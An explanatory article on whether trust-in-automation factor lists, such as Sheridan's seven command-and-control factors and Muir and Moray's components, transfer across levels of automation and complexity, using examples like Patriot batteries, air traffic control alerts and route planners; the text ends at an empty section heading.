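# Do trust-in-automation frameworks apply at every level of automation? Why they fit complex decision aids better than simple devices

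## Trust in machines and the question of transfer

Researchers on trust in automation study why people rely on some machines and disregard others. Their work is part of human factors, the study of how people and equipment work together, and much of it deals with workplaces where a wrong choice can have serious consequences, such as cockpits, process plants and air traffic control rooms. Relying on a machine too much or too little can cause problems. In *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review in the journal *Human Factors*, Lee and See describe how the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its automated navigation system malfunctioned and the crew did not intervene. They also cite paper mills where operators undermined the potential benefits of automatic controllers by rejecting them.

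Researchers often explain such cases with lists of trust factors, which are properties of a system, or of the user's relation to it, that raise or lower trust. The engineer Thomas Sheridan proposed an early list of seven factors in 1988 for command-and-control systems. Lee and See give some reason to doubt that a designer can use the same list for a warning light, a route planner and a machine that acts alone. In their account, trust guides reliance when the automation is too complex for anyone to understand completely, and there is very little to understand about a warning light.

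### The systems in question

Automation is a device or system that partly or fully carries out a function a person previously carried out. This definition comes from a US National Research Council panel. Kelly, Boardman and colleagues (2003) adopted it for EUROCONTROL, the European air navigation safety organisation, in their report on air traffic management (ATM), *Guidelines for Trust in Future ATM Systems*. Cruise control is an everyday example. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2005) point out in *The Human Side of Automation* that a skilled driver can hold a steady speed unaided but may choose to leave that to the mechanism.

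Under this definition, new equipment counts as automation only if it changes who does the work. Kelly and colleagues give the example of replacing a controller's old radar display with a sharp colour screen, which is not automation if the controller's tasks stay the same. An electronic replacement for the paper strips that controllers use to follow each flight does count, because it changes who handles the coordination between sectors of airspace.

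A decision aid is automation that gives a diagnosis, forecast or recommendation and leaves the decision to a person. For example, a car's route planner proposes a route, and the driver decides whether to follow it.

In supervisory control, a person sets goals, monitors an automatic controller and steps in when needed. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, describe the supervisor's work as a cycle of planning, instructing the computer, monitoring it, intervening and learning from the result. Their simplest example is a lift operator who sees a passenger about to enter and presses the "door open" button to reverse the automatically closing door.

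Commanders use a command-and-control system to gather information, make decisions and direct forces. The official US military definition, which NIST's *Command and Control* reproduces, covers personnel, communications, facilities and procedures as well as equipment. IEEE's *Command And Control Systems* includes civil authorities and lists emergency management among the uses. A police control room is the version most people have dealt with. Dorset Police's *Command and Control* (2025), a reply to a freedom-of-information request, describes a single room where up to 12 call takers and 10 dispatchers work at one time.

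A command-and-control system can contain all the other kinds of system. Hawley and colleagues describe Missile Minder, an early computer-based system for US air defence. It held the status reports and intelligence on which commanders based their decisions, and it recommended which weapons to use against which threats. Operators could also let it generate the commands for an air battle automatically. One installation therefore combined an information display, a decision aid and an automatic controller. This complicates any transfer of trust factors, because a factor may matter only because the system makes recommendations, for example, and so may not matter in a device that makes none.

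### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

Lee and See define trust as a person's attitude that an agent "will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. The agent can be a person or a machine. Users are vulnerable when they stand to lose something. A driver touring for pleasure who doesn't mind wrong turns, for example, hardly needs to trust the route planner.

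In 2000, Madsen and Gregor proposed a narrower definition of trust, for intelligent decision aids. As *In AI We Trust?* (2019) quotes it, trust is how confident a user is in the aid's recommendations, actions and decisions, and how willing the user is to act on them. Although the definition is limited to such aids, it broadens the state of mind that counts as trust by including willingness to act. *In AI We Trust?* treats this as part of a wider inconsistency in the literature, where some researchers define trust as an attitude, others as an intention and others as a behaviour.

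Kelly and colleagues adapted Madsen and Gregor's definition of trust for air traffic control by replacing "artificially intelligent decision aid" with "computer-based tool", because the original term suggested expert systems too strongly. Their summary version also drops the user's confidence and keeps only the willingness to act. The new wording applies the definition to a new class of machines, but whether trust in those machines has the same causes is an empirical question.

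Users rely on automation when they act on its output or leave a task to it. Lee and See distinguish reliance from trust using a framework from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour as far as circumstances permit. They treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour, so many other factors can intervene between the two. An operator may trust a controller and intend to use it, but have no time to switch it on. Workload and operators' confidence in their own skill also affect whether they rely on it.

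Schlicker, Baum and colleagues (2025), in *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?*, also note that time pressure can make people act as if they trust a system when they do not. They add that people who trust a system may still do a task themselves if they think the risks are high. An observer therefore cannot conclude that a user trusts a system just because the user accepts its recommendation.

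Trustworthiness, by contrast, consists of the properties of a machine that would justify trust, whether or not anyone trusts it. Schlicker and colleagues distinguish this actual trustworthiness from perceived trustworthiness, which can differ between two people who face the same system, since one may judge it by experience and the other by a certification label. Sheridan and Hennessy had already argued in 1984 that the operator's behaviour follows from perceived trustworthiness, so an operator who wrongly doubts a sound controller will spend extra time checking it, and beyond some point will prefer to do the job by hand.

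### Calibration

Calibration is the match between a user's trust and the system's capabilities. Overtrust is trust that exceeds those capabilities, and undertrust, which Lee and See call distrust, is trust that falls short of them. Kelly and colleagues observe that low trust is appropriate when a system is unreliable.

Suppose a route planner finds the fastest road on 80 trips out of 100, while a driver using her own judgement finds it on 70. If she expects the planner to succeed 80 times, her trust is well calibrated. If she expects 60, she undertrusts it, relies on her own judgement, and gets the fastest road on 70 trips instead of 80. Suppose snow then reduces the planner's successes to 50 while hers stay at 70. If she still expects 80 and follows the planner, she overtrusts it and gets the fastest road on 20 fewer trips in every 100 than she would on her own.

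The driver's trust became miscalibrated in the snow because it stayed the same when the planner became less capable. Lee and See describe this as low temporal specificity, meaning that trust reflects a system's long-run record but not changes in its capability from one moment or situation to the next. The example also shows that poor calibration is not always harmful. Had the driver expected 75 successes in dry weather, she would have slightly undertrusted the planner but still followed it, because 75 is better than her own 70. An error in trust changes what she does only if it leads her to misjudge whether she or the planner would do better.

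The percentages are a simplification, because trust is an attitude and a forecast of success rates captures only part of it. Schlicker and colleagues note that researchers define and measure calibration in quite different ways, which makes it risky to compare results from studies that have little in common besides the term.

### What transfer would require

To carry over from one kind of system to another, a trust factor should have meaning for the new system, vary enough there to matter, and help predict reliance. These are working criteria for this reference, not a published standard. A factor's fit is the extent to which it meets all three.

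Trust questionnaires show how easily a factor can become meaningless when applied to a different system. *Metrics for Explainable AI* (2018) reviewed scales for measuring trust in automation and found several that suit only the application they were made for. A scale for robots includes the question "Is it friendly?" and an item on whether the robot acts as part of a team. Another, made for a device that searches aerial photographs for camouflaged soldiers, has users estimate how many errors they will make in 200 trials. Only a few of its items can be reworded for other systems, and an existing scale already contained those. No one can sensibly say whether a fuel warning light is friendly, but people may tick a box anyway, so getting answers does not prove that a question was meaningful.

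A factor can fail the test of variation even when it makes sense for the device, so the failure is harder to notice. Understandability has a clear meaning for a fuel warning light, but almost every driver understands the light, so understanding cannot explain why one driver stops for petrol and another carries on. A quantity that stays constant cannot correlate with anything. Understanding may still matter. If a carmaker replaced the light with an obscure code, some drivers would understand it and others would not, and the factor would begin to separate those who act from those who don't. A failure therefore applies only to a particular range of systems and users, and a new design can undo it.

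A trust framework has to predict whether people rely on a system, not only how much they say they trust it. A user who likes a system may rate it highly on everything, so that ratings of understandability and trust rise together without any difference in behavior. Some scales include questions about reliance, such as whether the user would follow the machine's advice, but the answer is a stated intention, which is weaker evidence than a log of what the user did.

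According to *Metrics for Explainable AI*, none of the scales it reviewed treats trust as a process; researchers measure it once, after participants have finished their tasks. A single measurement would miss a factor that strongly affects reliance in the first week of use but matters less later.

### A doubt from air traffic control

EUROCONTROL was preparing for more computer assistance in control rooms, and its project on the subject rested on the premise that the dimensions of trust apply to air traffic control as much as to industrial process control. In their review, Kelly and colleagues asked, "Is this assumption really valid?" Most of the research had come from simulated process plants, and only a few studies dealt with air traffic.

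Trust frameworks may suit air traffic control because the job depends on trust. Pilots have to trust controllers to give safe instructions, controllers have to trust pilots to follow them, and both have to trust their equipment. But the review reports some evidence that controllers do not think in terms of trusting their system. They ask whether it works, and they will not use it again if it fails in a critical way. The word "trust" does not appear in the published evaluations of one tool, an alert for conflicts between aircraft.

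The absence of the word "trust" is weak evidence against applying the framework. Those evaluations discuss nuisance alerts and effectiveness, which are close to reliability and usefulness on Sheridan's list, so the factors may well be meaningful to people who don't use the term. The controllers' habit of sorting tools into those that work and those that don't is a more serious problem. If it describes how they act as well as how they talk, the seven factors add little predictive value once a tool's operational record is known.

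The review also reports a survey by the Dutch National Aerospace Laboratory, in which over 60% of controllers disagreed with the statement that they did not trust new air traffic control technology. Managers tended to expect controllers to distrust it. The survey confirmed that reliability was a key factor in controllers' trust, yet controllers had come to accept and rely on simpler tools with known reliability problems. Kelly and colleagues conclude that controllers will trust automation as long as they understand its limitations and clearly see the benefit of using it.

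If they are right, understanding matters for simple tools too, which makes it harder to treat it as a factor only for complex ones. But the conclusion is an interpretation of opinions. To test it, a researcher would have to vary what controllers know about a tool's limits and record whether they rely on it differently.

EUROCONTROL's question also concerned a change of workplace rather than a change in the kind of automation. A chemical plant and an air traffic control centre can each contain both simple alarms and complex automatic controllers, so a trust factor could apply to the controllers in both workplaces but not to the alarms in either.

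## The seven command-and-control factors and the lists that followed

Sheridan's 1988 conference paper, *Trustworthiness of Command and Control Systems*, lists seven factors: reliability, robustness, familiarity, understandability, explication of intention, usefulness and dependence. Kelly and colleagues describe them as "attributes or causes" of trust and report his claim that they would let researchers define trust in observable terms, measure it and model it. The difference between an attribute and a cause matters because a researcher can use familiarity to predict trust if it causes trust, but if familiarity is part of what trust means, the two occur together by definition.

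### Why command and control calls for such a list

Commanders have to act on uncertain information, sometimes within seconds, and a mistake can kill people on their own side. In *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan warn that operators in these conditions can trust automation so much that the mission suffers.

The software is also hard to judge. In *Studies and Analyses of Vulnerabilities in Aided Adversarial Decision Making*, Llinas, Drury and colleagues (1998) examine decision aids that combine reports from many sensors into an estimate of the situation and the threat. Users without exceptional insight into the problem may never learn how often such an aid is right. Llinas and colleagues mention experiments in which researchers planted errors in an aid and operators accepted the results with high confidence.

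Checking takes attention that a busy operator may not have. Cummings and colleagues report a simulation in which operators supervising Tomahawk cruise missiles had significantly worse performance and situation awareness with 16 missiles at once than with 8 or 12. In another study, military personnel tried two displays for matching missiles to missions. They found that the detailed display created too much work, but that the graphical one, which used a search algorithm to narrow the options, gave too little detail to understand the problem fully.

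A commander who cannot check a system's answer in time has to judge it by other signs, such as the system's track record or its explanation of its reasoning. Most of Sheridan's factors are such signs. The pressures behind these factors also exist outside the military, and Cummings and colleagues extend their analysis to air traffic control and emergency response.

### The seven factors in a Patriot battery

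The Patriot air-defence missile system can illustrate the whole list. According to Cummings and colleagues, the system has a semi-automatic mode, in which an operator must approve each launch, and an automatic mode, in which the operator has about 15 seconds to veto a launch. Crews typically leave it in automatic mode. During the 2003 war in Iraq, Patriot missiles shot down a British Tornado on 23 March and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April. Problems in the automatic mode are the suspected cause.

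The definitions below come from Sheridan's restatement of his list in *Individual Differences in Attributes of Trust in Automation* (2019), so they may differ in detail from what he meant in 1988. Applying them to Patriot illustrates the definitions but does not explain the accidents.

Reliability, which Sheridan now calls statistical reliability, is the lack of error in the automation. For Patriot, one measure would be the share of aircraft and missiles that it identifies correctly. A known fault is that false targets appear on the operators' screens when several batteries operate close together.

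Robustness is the ability and flexibility to perform variations of the task. It concerns what happens when conditions differ from those in which an error rate was measured. Suppose a battery identifies 99% of objects correctly when it operates alone and 80% when it is near other batteries. If it made 900 of its last 1,000 identifications while alone, its overall accuracy is about 97%. A commander who knows only that figure would not know that accuracy drops to 80% when another battery is nearby.

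Usefulness is the ability to do what matters most, for example in balancing benefits against drawbacks. An air-defence system has to stop incoming missiles and spare friendly aircraft. Two systems with the same error rate can differ greatly in usefulness if one wastes missiles on false targets and the other fires at friendly aircraft.

Understandability is the automation's transparency about how and why it is acting. Explication of intention means telling the user what the automation will do next. In Patriot's automatic mode, the operator knows that the battery will fire unless someone intervenes, so its intention is clear. But this does not explain why the system has classified the target as hostile, and 15 seconds is too short to rule out a false target or to confirm by other means whether an aircraft is friendly. Conversely, an operator might know every rule the system follows and still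 not know which of several targets it will engage next.

Familiarity comes from the user's past experience with the automation. The US Army acknowledged after the accidents that it had no standard for Patriot training, so crews may have had quite different experience with the system. An operator can also become familiar with a system over years of use without understanding why it classifies targets as it does.

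Dependence is how much the user depends on the automation compared with other ways of doing the task. An Army account of the war described soldiers as "100% reliant" on Patriot despite its known faults. A crew with 15 seconds and no other way to identify an aircraft depends on the system, whatever the crew members think of it.

### Five properties of the machine and two of the user

Sheridan divides the list in two. Reliability, usefulness, robustness, understandability and explication of intention are properties of the automation that make it trustworthy. Familiarity and dependence belong to the user. This division matters when studying trust because, when a new crew takes over a battery, the battery's reliability stays the same but the crew's familiarity with it may be much lower, or even zero.

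Understandability seems to depend on the user as well as the machine. An explanation that satisfies an engineer may mean little to a recruit, and Sheridan expects only a narrow group of users to be able to understand any particular kind of automation. A researcher who measures understandability once, as a fixed property of the system, will miss these differences between users.

Using dependence to predict reliance is circular if dependence simply means that people use the automation, because reliance means the same thing. Dependence becomes a useful predictor only if the researcher measures it separately, for instance by counting the alternatives open to the user. Sheridan's definition of trust makes the overlap harder to avoid, because it includes the propensity to use the automation and allows researchers to measure trust by what people do. Kelly and colleagues list twelve main dimensions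 of trust from the research literature, which include all seven of Sheridan's factors except dependence.

Sheridan proposes that all seven factors apply "to automation in general", but he describes his article as a concept paper that lacks empirical data. He also writes that which factor matters most "totally depends on context", and his examples range from a reactor's emergency shutdown to a coffee maker.

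To test the factors, he proposes asking people to rank or weight them and to rate how similar they are in meaning, since he expects some to overlap. He thinks a broad sample of people, asked about automation in general, would disagree so much that the results might be meaningless for any particular type. He therefore recommends asking the expected users of one type of automation at a time, such as airline pilots, anaesthesiologists or people who use washing machines.

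The answers would guide design. If users weighted reliability heavily, designers should protect it even when doing so weakens other factors. A heavy weight on understandability or explication of intention would suggest that users had trouble following what the automation was doing, as airline pilots did when they moved to highly automated flight management computers.

Sheridan's general claim thus covers only the first part of fit, whether a factor has meaning for a system. Each of the seven questions makes some sense for a washing machine. He leaves it to his proposed measurements to establish whether the answers vary between washing machines or their users, and whether the answers predict what people do.

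He also doubts that seven factors will be enough as automation becomes more intelligent, and adds six from the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's account of human morality: care, liberty, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. For a machine, loyalty would include remembering and adapting to each user's way of working. A survey described by Cummings and colleagues gives some reason to look beyond the original list. It asked US military pilots about flying with drones as wingmen, and one said a drone could never replace the trust and loyalty he shared with human wingmen. A more reliable or more understandable drone might not change his mind. But drones did not yet fill this role, so the pilots' opinions may poorly predict how they would treat a drone after flying with one for a year.

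### Lists that began with human relationships

Unlike Sheridan, who started from military systems, other researchers built on ideas about trust between people. In 1985 the psychologists Rempel, Holmes and Zanna proposed that trust in close relationships has three components, which develop in order. Predictability concerns specific behaviour, such as whether a partner comes home when promised. Dependability concerns the qualities a person attributes to the partner based on such behaviour. Faith is a conviction about the future that goes beyond the evidence, for example that the partner would stay through an illness the couple has never faced.

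Beginning in the 1980s, Bonnie Muir applied these ideas to machines, including decision aids. As Llinas and colleagues recount, her 1987 paper also drew on the sociologist Bernard Barber, who defined trust as three expectations: that the natural and moral order will persist, that a partner will be technically competent, and that the partner will meet fiduciary responsibilities, acting in good faith on one's behalf. Muir considered technical competence the central element of trust between people and computers.

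Good faith becomes important when an aid's knowledge exceeds the user's. The user then cannot judge the aid's competence and can only assume that it serves the right goals. Explanations may help, but they can be too sophisticated for the person who needs them. Llinas and colleagues conclude that the more an aid makes up for knowledge its user lacks, the more it needs to communicate its intentions and its understanding of the user's goals. This is a reason to expect explication of intention to matter more for an expert medical or military aid than for a machine whose work the user can judge directly.

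Muir's approach can also take the form of an equation, which Llinas and colleagues suggest as a basis for experiments:

T = B₀ + B₁X₁ + B₂X₂ + B₃X₃ + B₄X₁X₂ + B₅X₁X₃ + B₆X₂X₃ + B₇X₁X₂X₃

Here T is trust, X₁ is persistence, X₂ is technical competence and X₃ is fiduciary responsibility. The B terms are constants that an experimenter would have to estimate. The product terms let the effect of each expectation depend on the others. Raising competence by one unit, for example, changes trust by B₂ + B₄X₁ + B₆X₃ + B₇X₁X₃. If B₆ is positive and the other product terms are zero, raising competence increases trust more among users who believe the system serves their interests than among users who doubt it.

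Muir and Moray later used six components: predictability, dependability, faith, competence, responsibility and reliability. *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* (Jian, Bisantz and colleagues, 1998) describes this as an additive model. In a purely additive model, the amount each component contributes does not depend on the levels of the others.

The choice between the two forms affects whether results transfer. Suppose good faith matters for a decision aid but has no meaning for a simple alarm. In an additive model, a researcher could drop good faith and keep the other weights. With product terms, the weight of competence depends on the level of good faith, so a weight measured on decision aids could be wrong for alarms even though competence has a clear meaning for both.

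Llinas and colleagues also follow Muir in applying the stages of human trust to machines. At first, trust depends on whether the aid behaves consistently in similar conditions, and people tend to conclude too much from a few cases. An aid with fewer possible outputs should be easier to predict and so easier to trust at this stage. Later, trust depends more on the aid's record under risk or stress. A user who overrides the aid in every difficult case never learns whether it would have worked.

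The analogy with people has some experimental support. Kelly and colleagues report that experiments by Muir, some of them with Moray, showed that the three-part model of human trust, developed for couples, could usefully describe trust in machines. But Muir found that the expectation of competence best captured what operators meant when they said they trusted a machine. Competence is not one of the model's three components, so the model needed an addition to describe operators well.

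Jian and colleagues object that lists like these rest on researchers' theories of trust rather than on data about its components. As the first step towards collecting such data, they asked seven graduate students of linguistics or English to judge whether 138 words were related to trust. The students rated some words from earlier questionnaires as unrelated, including "familiarity", which is on Sheridan's list, but the researchers kept those words for continuity with previous work. The sample was small, and the students were judging what words mean. Their answers suggest that familiarity is not part of what people mean by trust, but it could still cause trust.

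### Performance, process and purpose

By 2004 there were so many lists that Lee and See proposed sorting their contents into the three groups Lee and Moray had identified in 1992. Performance is what the automation does, including its reliability and ability. Process is how it works, especially whether its methods suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether people are using it as the designers intended.

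Lee and See liken Sheridan's robustness to performance and his understandability to process. His explication of intention concerns what the machine will do next, so it differs from their purpose, which is the designer's reason for building the machine. A Patriot operator could know which target the battery will engage next without knowing whether its designers meant it to work in airspace crowded with friendly aircraft.

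Familiarity and dependence do not obviously fit under performance, process or purpose. Those three are kinds of information about the automation, whereas familiarity is how much experience the user has had in which to gather that information. Dependence describes the user's alternatives to the automation, and learning more about the system does not necessarily provide any.

The three groups have an advantage over a plain list because Lee and See explain how users can infer one kind of information from another. A user who sees good results may infer that the method is sound, and a user who understands the method can estimate how well it will perform. Lee and See add that trust with a single basis can be quite volatile, and that having several bases can make it more stable. Two users with equal trust would then behave differently after a failure if one knew only the system's record and the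 other also understood how it worked.

### Where the lists match and where they do not

In 2019 Sheridan compared his factors with Muir and Moray's six and argued that the terms mostly agree, though he conceded that others could dispute the matches. The table lists Muir and Moray's terms, each followed by the closest term from Rempel and colleagues or from Barber, and then by Sheridan's match. The Lee and See column is based on how Lee and See sorted the same or similar terms in other researchers' lists.

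| Muir and Moray | Closest earlier term | Sheridan's match | Lee and See's group | Objection to Sheridan's match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | None | Reliability | Performance | None of substance |
| Predictability | Predictability (Rempel and colleagues) | Understandability | Performance or process | People can predict machines they do not understand |
| Dependability | Dependability (Rempel and colleagues) | Usefulness | Process | A machine can be dependable at an unimportant task |
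| Competence | Technical competence (Barber) | Robustness | Performance | A machine can be competent at one fixed task |
| Faith | Faith (Rempel and colleagues) | Familiarity and explication of intention | Purpose | Faith goes beyond the evidence that these supply |
| Responsibility | Fiduciary responsibility (Barber) | Familiarity and dependence | Purpose | People may depend on a machine for lack of an alternative |

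Only the first match is straightforward, and even there Sheridan writes "Both include predictability". He presumably meant reliability, since he deals with predictability separately.

He matches predictability with understandability on the grounds that users who understand how automation works can predict what it will do. That is often true, but users can also predict what automation will do without understanding it. Most passengers know what a lift will do when they press a button, though few could explain its control system. This difference is greatest for simple devices, whose behaviour is easy to learn by watching. Evidence that predictability matters for such a device is therefore not evidence that understandability matters too. Lee and See classify predictability inconsistently, placing it under performance in their text but under process when they sort another author's list.

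Matching dependability with usefulness confuses how steadily a machine works with how useful its work is. A route planner that always finds the shortest route is dependable, but it is not much use to a lorry driver who needs to avoid low bridges. Competence and robustness are a closer match, since handling variations of a task is one way to be competent. But Barber's idea of competence also includes everyday routine performance, which may involve no variation.

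Sheridan's matches for faith and responsibility are weaker than his others. He writes that familiarity and knowledge of the machine's intentions encourage faith, and that familiarity and dependence produce a sense of the machine's responsibility. He is describing what causes faith and a sense of responsibility, which does not make his factors equivalent to them. The second causal claim is also doubtful. Patriot crews depended completely on their system, but that does not show they thought it was acting responsibly.

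These mismatches limit how far evidence about one list applies to another. An experiment on Muir and Moray's faith or competence does not necessarily test Sheridan's familiarity or robustness. Combining such experiments requires comparing the questions participants answered, because studies can use the same word for different things or measure the same thing under different names.

In *IMPACTS*, a later model from military research, Hou, Ho and Dunwoody (2021) name seven characteristics that a system must show to gain and keep its human partner's trust: intention, measurability, performance, adaptivity, communication, transparency and security. They used the model to design a decision aid for engaging targets, and subject-matter experts in a large exercise gave positive feedback. That feedback supports the aid as a whole but doesn't show which of the seven characteristics the experts approved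 of. All seven describe the system, so the list no longer includes the user's familiarity and dependence.

Security is an addition to Sheridan's list, which has no separate factor for hostile interference even though he wrote it for military systems. Llinas and colleagues pointed out in 1998 that earlier research on trust had not considered an enemy who corrupts the information inside a decision aid. Such an attack could suddenly make an aid's good record misleading. It would also weaken Barber's expectation of persistence, since an aid that had behaved sensibly for months might begin to give irrational recommendations in circumstances its users could not predict.

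## Level of automation and complexity are different things

Sheridan applies his seven factors to automation in general, which ranges from machines that only advise to machines that act without human approval. Machines also differ in how hard their behavior is for users to predict or check. These two differences often occur together, so a researcher who finds that a factor matters for one machine but not another may not know which difference is responsible.

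### The ten-level scale

The best-known scale of authority comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), which reviews how people control underwater vehicles from a distance. An operator searching for an object on the seabed, or picking it up with a mechanical arm, can do all the work by hand or leave some of it to a computer. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) revised the scale, and Kelly and colleagues reproduce the revised version for air traffic control. The table paraphrases the revised version and adds what each level leaves to the person.

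| Level | What the computer does | The person's part |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | Makes every decision and takes every action |
| 2 | Sets out all the options | Chooses an option and acts |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Chooses from the shortlist and acts |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Accepts or rejects it, and acts |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Approves or refuses |
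| 6 | Acts unless the person vetoes the action within a set time | Can veto |
| 7 | Acts, then always reports | Learns of the action afterwards |
| 8 | Acts, and reports if the person asks | Has to ask |
| 9 | Acts, and reports only if it decides to | May never learn of the action |
| 10 | Decides everything and acts alone | None |

Decision aids sit roughly at levels 2 to 4. A route planner that offers three routes is at level 3, and one that offers a single route is at level 4. Level 5 is borderline because the person still decides but the machine carries out the decision. *Human Trust-based Feedback Control* (Akash, McMahon et al., 2020) would exclude level 5, because it describes the user of a decision aid as both making the final decision and acting on it. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) includes an aid that carries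 out repairs once the operator confirms them.

### What changes for the user

Up to level 5, the computer acts only with the person's agreement. At level 6, it acts unless the person stops it. Patriot's semi-automatic mode is at level 5, and its automatic mode, which allows only a veto, is at level 6.

The change from level 5 to level 6 affects how researchers can measure reliance. An operator who approves a suggestion at level 5 has at least responded to it, but one who lets the veto time run out at level 6 may have agreed with the machine or may have been looking at another screen.

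A time limit can also distort comparisons between levels of automation. Manzey and colleagues discuss an earlier experiment by Lorenz and others, who compared an aid that recommended repairs with one that carried them out unless the operator objected. Only the second aid gave operators a fixed time to respond. The two groups therefore differed in both time pressure and authority, which made the results hard to interpret.

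From level 7 upwards, the person cannot stop an action in advance. Levels 7, 8 and 9 differ only in what the person finds out about the machine's actions. This matters for trust because users who never hear about some of those actions have to judge the machine on an incomplete record.

Even level 10 does not remove people entirely. Kelly and colleagues note that in modern air traffic control centres, engineers continuously operate a separate system that monitors the centre's equipment. Someone elsewhere in the building may therefore still supervise a function that is fully automatic for the controller, with different information and different reasons to trust it.

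### Stages and degree of automation

The ten levels describe how a person and a computer share the work of choosing and acting. An aid that identifies a fault in a machine but doesn't suggest what to do about it doesn't clearly fit any of them. It gives more help than level 1 allows, but it doesn't reach level 2 because it offers no options.

Parasuraman and colleagues divide the work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A designer can automate each stage to a different extent. A system might collect all the data, analyse some of it and leave every decision to the user.

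Wickens and others later combined stage and level into a single idea, the degree of automation. Manzey and colleagues explain that the degree rises when a machine does more within a stage or takes on a later stage. An alarm that identifies a particular fault has a higher degree of automation than a master alarm, which shows only that something is wrong. An alarm that also recommends a response has an even higher degree.

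A simulation that Manzey and colleagues used shows how the two schemes apply to one system. Participants supervised a remote space capsule's life-support equipment, which kept oxygen, pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity within set ranges. Nine kinds of fault could occur, such as a leaking valve or a defective sensor. When one did, a master alarm came on and the participant had to find the cause, order the right repair and control the affected equipment by hand for the 60 seconds the repair took. Some did this unaided, and others had one of three aids.

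| Version | Analysing the fault | Choosing a response | Carrying it out | Place on the ten-level scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | Alarm shows that a fault exists; operator finds the cause | Operator | Operator | 1 |
| Diagnosis | Aid names the cause | Operator | Operator | No clear place |
| Diagnosis and advice | Aid names the cause | Aid recommends; operator decides | Operator | 4 |
| Diagnosis, advice and action | Aid names the cause | Aid recommends; operator confirms | Aid | 5 |

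The degree of automation rises with each row, but the ten-level scale fits the second row poorly. The stages also show that the version without an aid is partly automated, because the master alarm does a little of the analysis.

The capsule has no single level of automation. Dealing with faults is at level 1 when the operator has no aid, but temperature regulation is at level 7 or above because the equipment does it without human approval. A statement about a system's level of automation therefore needs to name the function.

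The stage may affect how much trust matters. Akash and colleagues argue that the usefulness of automation depends more on well-calibrated trust at the two later stages, because the user must accept or refuse the machine's decision or action. They add that automated gathering and analysis of information can improve on unaided human performance even when it is only 70% reliable. But misplaced trust can do harm at the analysis stage too. In the capsule example, an operator who believes a wrong diagnosis will probably order the wrong repair.

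### Complexity

Complexity is how hard it is for the user to predict or check what a system will do. In the capsule, operators could check most diagnoses by calling up two to four readings, depending on the fault. For the most complex faults, the readings were not enough, and operators had to intervene in the equipment to be certain of the cause. The aid had the same authority in both cases, but its diagnoses of the most complex faults were much harder to check.

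The level of automation can also rise without making the diagnosis harder to check. The second and third aids offered the same kind of diagnosis and plan, but the third had a higher level of automation because it also carried out the plan.

This definition concerns the user's task, not the number of parts inside the machine. A pocket calculator has an intricate circuit, but its user knows what it will do with a sum and can check the answer on paper. Complexity, like understandability, depends on the user, but it also depends on the time available. A diagnosis that takes an engineer a minute to check is more complex when there are only 15 seconds to check it.

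More information does not always make a system less complex for its user. Akash and colleagues cite research in which extra detail took longer to process or distracted people from what was critical. They also cite researchers who argue that openness can reduce trust when users cannot interpret the information or act on it.

Complexity is close to the opposite of Sheridan's understandability, so arguments linking the two can become circular. If a researcher classes a system as complex because its users find it hard to understand, the finding that complex systems are hard to understand follows from the definition. The researcher needs a separate measure of complexity, such as the number of readings a user must consult to check an answer, or how often users correctly predict what the system will do.

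At least one model of trust already treats a system's type and its complexity as separate influences. According to Zhang and colleagues, who study trust in automated vehicles, Hoff and Bashir's 2015 model lists the two as different parts of the situation in which trust forms.

### Four combinations

Complexity and level of automation together define four kinds of system. Both are matters of degree, so the examples in the grid are clear cases, and many real systems fall between them.

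| | Easy to predict and check | Hard to predict or check |
|---|---|---|
| **Low level: the person decides and acts** | An alert, such as a fuel warning light | A diagnostic aid or a route planner |
| **High level: the machine acts** | An automatic shutdown at a fixed limit | Automatic train routing or an AI agent |

A fuel warning light leaves the driver to decide what to do, and the driver can check it against the gauge. An automatic shutdown has far more authority, since it can stop a whole plant without an operator's approval, but if it always trips at the same pressure, operators know in advance what it will do.

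A route planner does not control the car, but the driver may not know why it recommends one road over another, and cannot drive both at once to check whether it was right. Automatic train routing sets the paths of trains through a network, and an AI agent is software that carries out a task over many steps. Both are also hard to predict, but unlike the route planner, they carry out their own decisions.

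A user can sometimes change the level of automation while barely changing the complexity. An AI agent that asks for approval before every step works at level 5. If the user turns off these requests, the same agent works at level 7 or above. Its reasoning is as hard to follow as before, but the user can no longer stop a bad step before the agent takes it.

### Why "lower" does not mean "simpler"

A machine's level of automation and its complexity often rise together because taking on another stage of a task usually gives the user more to check. For example, an aid that adds a recommendation to its diagnosis can be wrong about either. This makes "lower" and "simpler" easy to confuse.

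Kelly and colleagues describe the short-term conflict alert, which warns controllers that two aircraft may come too close, as one of the "lower" forms of automation. It has little authority, because the controller decides what to do. It is less clear that the alert is simple, because it has to predict where aircraft will go. Some of its warnings are still easy to judge, because controllers who have already dealt with a conflict know at once that the alert adds nothing.

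Controllers came to rely on this alert despite its known reliability problems. They may have tolerated its errors because they kept control of the aircraft, which is a matter of level, or because they could quickly recognise a useless warning, which is a matter of complexity. Calling the alert "lower" does not distinguish between these explanations. Controllers would also tolerate errors from a complex adviser if the first is right, but not if the second is.

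The same problem affects any comparison between a simple alarm and an AI agent. If understandability predicts reliance on the agent but not on the alarm, this could be because the agent acts alone or because it is hard to predict. To find out which, a researcher would also need to study the other two corners of the grid, such as a diagnostic aid and an automatic shutdown. If understandability also predicted reliance on the aid but not on the shutdown, complexity would be the better explanation. The opposite result would favour level of automation. If understandability predicted reliance only on the agent, the effect might require both high authority and high complexity.

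Some scales mix level of automation with complexity in their definitions. If a scale ranks machines by intelligence and puts those that follow fixed rules at the bottom, an automatic shutdown system gets a low level of automation, even though no one has to approve what it does.

### Objections to level scales

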